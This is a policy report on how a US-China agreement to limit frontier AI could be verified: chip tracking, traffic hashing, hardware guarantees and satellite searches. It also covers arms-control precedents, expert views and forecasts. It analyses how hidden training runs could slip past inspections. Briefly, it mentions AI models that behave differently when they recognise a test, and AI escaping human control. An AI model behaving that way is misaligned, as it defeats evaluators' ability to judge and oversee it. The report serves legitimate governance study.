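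Location verification reveals little beyond a chip's general location, but it can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Beijing could not trust results from servers that Nvidia ran, so each government would need its own servers close to the other's data centres.

### Checking what the chips are doing

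Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the work a data centre reports with the work its chips could have done. The 100-day run above uses 2.9 million chip-days. A country with a million AI chips in declared sites would have 100 million chip-days available over the same period. Inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of that time to rule out the run, and more than 99.97% to rule out a run of 10^24 operations.

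They would also have to add up the unexplained time across the country. As Scher and Thiergart point out, developers are getting better at splitting a training run between data centres, so small gaps at 20 sites could together hide one large run.

Inspectors could test whether the reports are true by re-running samples of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need to know that the operator had given them the real code and data. A *hash* is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it changes if the file changes. If the operator hands over hashes as the work is done, inspectors can tell if it later substitutes a more innocent-looking file.

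*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The device copies the signals on each cable, and the inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator can monitor the line carrying the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving on it. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

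A fairly small sample can be enough. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. About 510 checks would give the 40% chance that was enough in the earlier example. This assumes that inspectors recognise a false record when they re-run it, which can be hard because AI programs can give slightly different results each time.

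The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would monitor only the entrances, so a forbidden run could still take place inside the building. The results couldn't easily leave unnoticed, provided inspectors had also ruled out secret connections.

The re-running could take place in a neutral data centre that both governments help to build and guard, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The operator would bring its data and the inspectors would bring their tests, and neither could see the other's. The inspectors need this protection too, because their tests may contain dangerous knowledge and are useful only while the questions stay secret.

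A cruder method, which would need no access to code, is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, since that mostly involves sending out text. But it would contribute little to a large training run, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need to see the cables and make sure nobody changed them.

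### Guarantees built into the hardware

Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell models, support *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each could keep its own data private. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach widely now. But its designers built it for commercial customers, and he would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

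*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to put an extra processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's work with what the owner had declared, or block forbidden work. Governments could later agree on new rules and install them as software. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

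Building a processor that both countries trust may take longer. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to examine any American design closely. The two countries could design the processor together and justify each choice to the other. Or each device could contain two processors, one from each country, and lock itself if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

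Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in every thousand in detail. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With the 29,000 needed for the hidden run, discovery would be almost certain. But a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model, and the sample would then have a 0.1% chance of including it.

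### Searching for undeclared sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

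Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres, because there are too many to investigate individually. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors would also need to get the records from local power companies, whereas they could use satellite images without anyone's permission.

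The 100-day run of 10^26 operations therefore needs a site large enough for satellites to find, if its owner does not try to hide it. Spread over a year, the same run would need a site close to the limit of what satellites can find. A run of 10^24 needs far too small a site to be found this way. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed them, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their 10 MW threshold comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

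The search for hidden sites matters most when an agreement begins. If inspectors then track every new chip from the factory, the operators of a hidden site can't easily expand it or replace its equipment.

People may reveal activity that satellites miss. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues would add staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. In a hypothetical case where 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%, or perhaps lower, because a government would choose them for their loyalty. In either country, employees who contacted a foreign government could face spying charges. An agreement would have to give them a legal way to report and protect them afterwards, and outsiders would find it difficult to confirm that the protection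 was real.

### Field tests in 2026

Engineers have begun to test some of these methods on working equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot system for re-running work, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that an operator has wiped a chip's memory.

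A second company, Lucid Computing, is setting up a test in a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with a total of 16 H100s and try to confirm where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they are running. Experts at the institute will then try to defeat the system with attacks they choose and don't show Lucid beforehand. The results will be public even if the system fails, but none have appeared yet.

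The independent attackers make this test especially useful, because engineers have mostly tried to make verification work rather than break it. But the hidden run in the example is about 1,800 times larger than the test. Lucid Computing acknowledges that it doesn't know how to scale its system to 100,000 chips and that the system is not ready for a treaty.

Lucid aims to estimate a chip's computing from its power use to within 10%. Even at that accuracy, a 10% error in the same direction across a million chips would amount to 10 million chip-days over 100 days, more than three times what the hidden run needs. Power readings could reveal computing at a site that was supposed to be idle, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to enforce a cap at a busy one.

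### Promises that are easier to check

Harack and colleagues assess which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Promise | Today | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| To pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| To share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| To follow rules about computing in data centres | No | Yes |
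| To detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Perhaps |
| To follow rules about AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A compute cap belongs in the third row of the table. The "no" for today applies to checks that protect both sides' secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A guard and an electricity meter are enough to check today that a data centre has been switched off. Verification is harder when an agreement allows some work and forbids the rest, because inspectors have to tell the two apart without learning too much about either. A stricter agreement may therefore need less technology, though governments would be less willing to sign it.

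A ban on an algorithm is much harder to verify than a cap on compute, because researchers can write a new training method in a few pages of code and test it on a handful of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research restrictions. These might uncover a large secret laboratory, but probably not two people developing a new method.

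Limits on how people use a finished model are also hard to check, because inspectors would have to know where every copy was. They could do so if the weights never left a well-guarded data centre, but not if the developer had published them. Testing before release is easier to verify. A developer could use confidential computing to show that the model it released is the one that passed.

Promises about weapons, such as the understanding on human control that Bessent described in November, are the hardest to verify. Military equipment moves, its software is secret, and an inspector who knew enough about a weapon to confirm that a human was in charge of it might also know how to defeat it.

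### Missiles, reactors and germs

Arms control offers examples of checks that worked and of an agreement that had none.

| Agreement | Checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, in force from 1988 | 20 short-notice inspections a year for each side, falling to 15 and then 10, and permanent inspectors at one missile factory in each country | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended as planned in 2001 |
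| New START, in force from 2011 | Up to 18 inspections a year for each side, regular exchanges of data, and notices when weapons moved | 328 inspections by 2020, and none after that |
| Nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Records of nuclear material, inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images | Inspectors make thousands of checks a year, but missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
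| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme |

The missile treaties let inspectors count weapons without learning how they worked. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' shape. Similarly, a hash can be used to check whether a computer file has changed without revealing its contents. American inspectors also lived near the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate. Inspectors could do something similar at a chip factory.

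New START also shows how much inspections depend on politics. The two sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and still hadn't resumed them when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer didn't include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

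The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. An AI agreement could similarly design its checks around the chip-days needed for a forbidden run, but would have to revise the number as software improved. Plutonium is also easier to trace, because handling it leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces years later, while a chip leaves no such evidence of its past computations.

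Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA later began to consider everything it knew about a country, including intelligence and the country's purchases abroad. Avellar and Grunewald apply the same lesson to chips and warn against relying on inspections of declared data centres.

The Soviet biological programme was a much larger deception. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then built a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Western officials suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected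 in 1989. Under the convention, a government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Verifying limits on AI is in some ways like verifying limits on biological weapons, because a harmless laboratory and a dangerous one can look alike from outside. But large AI training runs are easier to monitor, because each still takes thousands of chips from a few factories, while a weapons maker can grow germs from a tiny sample. This advantage will shrink if training runs need fewer chips.

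### Spying, back doors and better software

Governments often object that inspection is a form of spying, and they have evidence. American intelligence officers used the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s as cover, which helped the Iraqi government discredit the inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to lose if an inspector copied their model weights.

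Hashes and neutral data centres would reduce this risk because computers would do the inspecting. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, which inspectors might see. Some risk would remain, because each side would learn how many chips the other had, where they were and how heavily they were used, all of which would help it plan an attack. A government might accept this in return for the same information about its rival, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles.

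Hidden controls in chips are a more serious problem for China, because the best chips are American designs. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which the company denied. A law requiring exported chips to report their location would add to such fears. Independent experts can't easily determine whether a chip contains hidden controls because, according to Harack and colleagues, the whole structure of an advanced chip can't be checked without destroying it.

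The risk of back doors is a good reason to put monitoring equipment outside the chip. Network taps don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so each country could make its own or watch the other's production. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take only months to develop and install, while new functions inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's supply. External monitoring wouldn't remove existing back doors, but China could join an agreement without accepting new ones.

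Better software may be the hardest problem for verification, because it reduces the compute that a hidden training run needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year.

| Years after signing | Chips needed for the same ability in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 9,600 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

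After two years, satellites would probably miss a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks, because inspectors can track a chip from the factory or monitor it in a declared data centre no matter how few chips a dangerous training run needs.

The table may overstate the danger from a secret project. The threefold estimate comes from years when thousands of researchers worked openly and copied one another's ideas. If an agreement slowed that research, a small isolated team would have to make the discoveries itself. But it would still benefit from any discoveries made elsewhere, and from every year that governments failed to find the missing chips.

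## What experts think is feasible

Better verification would make a deeper agreement safer to sign, but few specialists expect the United States and China to negotiate one soon. Most expect regular talks, perhaps with some narrow work on risks that worry both governments. A smaller group wants limits on development but seldom claims that either government is ready to accept them.

There appears to be no systematic survey of specialists on this question. The evidence consists of interviews, panels and articles, in which people from a few American think tanks and Chinese universities appear repeatedly. Several of the Americans worked for the Biden administration, and some attended the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024, so their caution may partly reflect that shared experience.

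### Talks and little more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He reasons, VOA reported in early October, that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so China has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it.

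McGuire wants safety agreements to achieve more than he expects they will. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he has written that they should aim to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. He also wants Washington to keep tightening export controls, which he thinks would not rule out cooperation on safety.

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, was more pessimistic. He told the Los Angeles Times on 11 May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks that week. Mehta may still have been right about most policymakers, since the decision came from the top. The White House had only recently changed its position, out of alarm over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic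 model with unusual hacking abilities.

After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, who runs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a similar reason for modest expectations. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both also value AI for global competition.

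Some Americans think the two countries should go no further than talks, even if more were possible. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute shortly before the May summit, supports dialogue but advises Washington to sign nothing. It argues that binding agreements can weaken whichever side honours them and help the side that doesn't.

### Narrow work on shared risks

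Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect major breakthroughs in November either, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that three other specialists discussed the same problem at Brookings on 6 October. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that can contain them. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting by sharing limited information about incidents, including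 by discussing cases already in the news.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubted that arms control was the right model at this stage. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. American and Soviet negotiators could at least start from estimates of each other's missiles, but there is no agreed count of AI chips. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects.

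Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally treats any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But he also described the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI", and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks. His experience suggests that Chinese suspicion makes agreements slow to reach and limited in scope, but still possible.

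Finding the right negotiators is a more practical obstacle. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials wanted a joint working group whose members had both technical expertise and authority to negotiate. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, complained that China's scripted style of diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new as AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks China may be ready to create a Communist Party "leading group" on AI, which could give the Americans a clearer counterpart.

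### What Chinese scholars expect

Most Chinese scholars who publish on this subject work at state universities and government-linked institutes. Their views aren't official policy, but they help shape the domestic debate, as the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* points out.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has close ties to official advisers. Besides her post at Tsinghua's security centre, she is deputy dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance, according to the centre's Chinese version of her September article. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, heads the state's expert committee on AI.

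Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" in May. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that the main obstacles are more political than technical. She sees preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and thinks protecting children and adapting to changes in work may be the least sensitive subjects. She proposes appointing emergency contacts in the relevant agencies before attempting a fuller crisis mechanism. She criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and controls, but notes that Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue.

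Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 nuclear statement. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published on 13 May, Sun (2026) suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the statement's principle and extending it to other strategic weapons. He is cautious about technical cooperation on military AI because neither side is likely to reveal enough and verification is difficult. The Shenzhen understanding partly followed his plan. It went beyond nuclear weapons but didn't include other nuclear powers.

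On 14 May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, set three conditions for cooperation. Both sides must share information, because China won't accept being "folded passively" into procedures that Washington designs. The work must cover only serious risks, so that safety doesn't become an excuse to restrict open models or scientific exchange. And developing countries must help govern AI.

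An analysis from Fudan University later that month called the long-term prospects promising and described chips as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. Washington's November rule on renting chips abroad was a bad sign by that test. But an unnamed adviser to China's government, quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, said Beijing may no longer see a need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April.

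Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan scholar, was less hopeful. Before the September summit he expected no more than a statement of principles, and thought deeper cooperation might need "some accident or crisis". But in a Chinese-language paper, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang (2025) argue that China should both strengthen its own AI-enabled forces and seek more cooperation with the United States on military AI.

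The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. In May it published an essay arguing that only China and the United States can lead other countries towards effective AI governance. Liu Chong of CICIR wants the two countries to agree on terms for describing risks without sharing model parameters or core technology. His proposal would fit the narrow exchanges most American specialists expect. The ministry's head, Chen Yixin, was less encouraging in September, when he wrote that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He didn't mention talks with Washington.

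### Calls for something much stronger

Advocates of a strong agreement usually base their case much more on what they think the danger requires than on what governments seem willing to do. The halt that Scher and colleagues designed is one example.

*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict development only if models came close to causing global threats. A network of AI safety institutes that included China would judge whether a model was safe. Governments might find such a treaty easier to sign, because neither would give up anything immediately. But they would later have to agree on whether a model was dangerous enough to restrict, when much more would be at stake.

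Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune on 12 September that an agreement not to lose control of AI would be "like a one-page document", and that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel peace prize for reaching one. One page is enough for a promise like the 2024 nuclear statement. The draft by Scher and colleagues has 15 articles because it also defines the limits and provides for inspections.

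When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September, he also called for blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on distillation, smuggling and remote access to data centres. According to ABC News, his reason is that it would be a security risk if Chinese companies pulled ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

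Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump rejected it, saying he wanted to keep the American lead. Each government objected to the part of the package it thought would hurt its own position, since a slowdown alone would tend to shrink the American lead and the controls would tend to preserve it.

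Some Chinese developers also talk publicly about safety. Xiao cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have both emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment, though she doesn't suggest that either has called for a joint slowdown. In Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*, Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese company 01.AI says Americans may be wrong to assume that one country will squash others as one technology company squashes its competitors.

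### Forecasts and polls

The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold have asked several questions about US-China agreements. None is a strong guide.

| Site and date | Question | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | 144 | 9% |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Will both sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development"? | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
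| Metaculus, July 2025 | Will both be party to such a treaty? | Unknown | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | The same | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Will the official dialogue commit to a shared safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027? | Almost none | 25% |
| Manifold, 2026 | Will Washington lift controls on current advanced chips, or will major US and Chinese organisations agree to build a frontier model together? | Very few | 19% |

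The 9% forecast is the most useful because it has the most forecasters and concerns a limit on development, but it predates the September summit. The estimate for a treaty by 2030 fell by almost half between January and July 2025, which could reflect the changed wording, Trump's return to office, or a few people changing their minds. Betting markets can have even fewer participants. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* shows a May market with seven traders and $72 of bets.

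There appears to be no good poll in either country on a US-China AI agreement, but American pollsters have asked related questions. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In June, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), and most favoured safety measures over either a ban or leaving companies alone. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development.

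These results suggest that American voters would tolerate limits, but not necessarily that they would trust China to observe them. A poll from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. The sponsor's choice of wording may have affected the results, but distrust among voters in both parties would make a deal without strong verification hard to defend in Congress.

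### How earlier predictions turned out

In November 2023 China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post took this as a sign that the two rivals could work together on regulation. The two countries have not agreed on any joint regulation since.

After Biden and Xi met that month, Tsinghua researchers predicted that AI talks would be more fruitful on subjects such as crime and terrorism than on defence (*What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, translated by CSIS). So far, however, both restraints attributed to the two presidents concern military decisions, while the talks on criminals and terrorists have produced no published commitment. General promises about weapons may have been easier than practical work on crime because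 they required neither side to share anything.

Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* was more accurate. It judged a major agreement on trade and technology unlikely but expected the 2026 summits to help stabilise relations. The table compares more specific judgements from 2026 with what happened.

| Date | Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Mehta: almost no American policymakers support formal talks | Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks that week |
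| Mid-May | Bessent: talks could begin within four to eight weeks | The first session took place after about 18 weeks |
| September | Jiang: a statement of principles at most, and probably no joint working group | The governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no working group |
| Early October | Sisson: no major breakthroughs in November | Bessent described a spoken understanding on military AI |
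| 6 October | Chan: the November round could feasibly produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents | No account of the round is public |
| 10 November | Bessent: the two sides should exchange testing practices | Neither government has announced an exchange |

The sceptics underestimated how readily the two presidents would agree to talk, but no one who doubted that they would accept a burdensome limit has yet been proved wrong. This is weak evidence about 2030, since most of these judgements concerned a meeting only weeks away. Mythos also shows how quickly one new model can change a government's position. A long-range forecast therefore has to include a guess about future accidents and breakthroughs, as Jiang's remark about a crisis implies.

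### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of the danger. Sullivan says Chinese officials regarded an AI escaping human control as rather abstract, but they may be changing their minds. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after the Hugging Face attack, and Xue Lan has said that models shouldn't continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In *超越二元论*, Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University argues that when countries judge a risk differently, they also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. If he is right, simply comparing risk assessments could be useful before any negotiation over limits.

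Specialists also disagree about what China is trying to build. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on AGI, while China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China is simply behind, and points to Chinese developers' complaints about a lack of compute. If Kennedy is right, China would give up less by agreeing to ban superintelligence. But American officials might not believe a Chinese promise. Sheehan describes a suspicion in Washington that there could be a secret programme "hidden in the mountains".

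Estimates of the American lead in AI differ widely. China Daily cites an October finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmarks, down from 15% earlier in the year. But another estimate puts China's computing power at only a seventh of America's. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Even among Republicans, more people said China (30%) than the United States (17%).

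Bessent believes the American lead led China to negotiate, but *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* notes that Beijing has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it feels behind. A narrower gap might therefore make China more willing to discuss limits, but it could also make the United States less willing, because a smaller lead would leave it less room for mistakes.

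The last assumption concerns whether Beijing keeps its agreements. Many in Washington think China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the 2015 deal on hacking ended up hurting American companies. Under the hacking deal, both governments promised not to steal trade secrets online. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The case supports doubts about Chinese commitments that are hard to verify, though it also suggests even a weak deal can change behaviour for a time.

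Beijing has its own reasons to doubt American promises. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that this left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but his term ends in January 2029.
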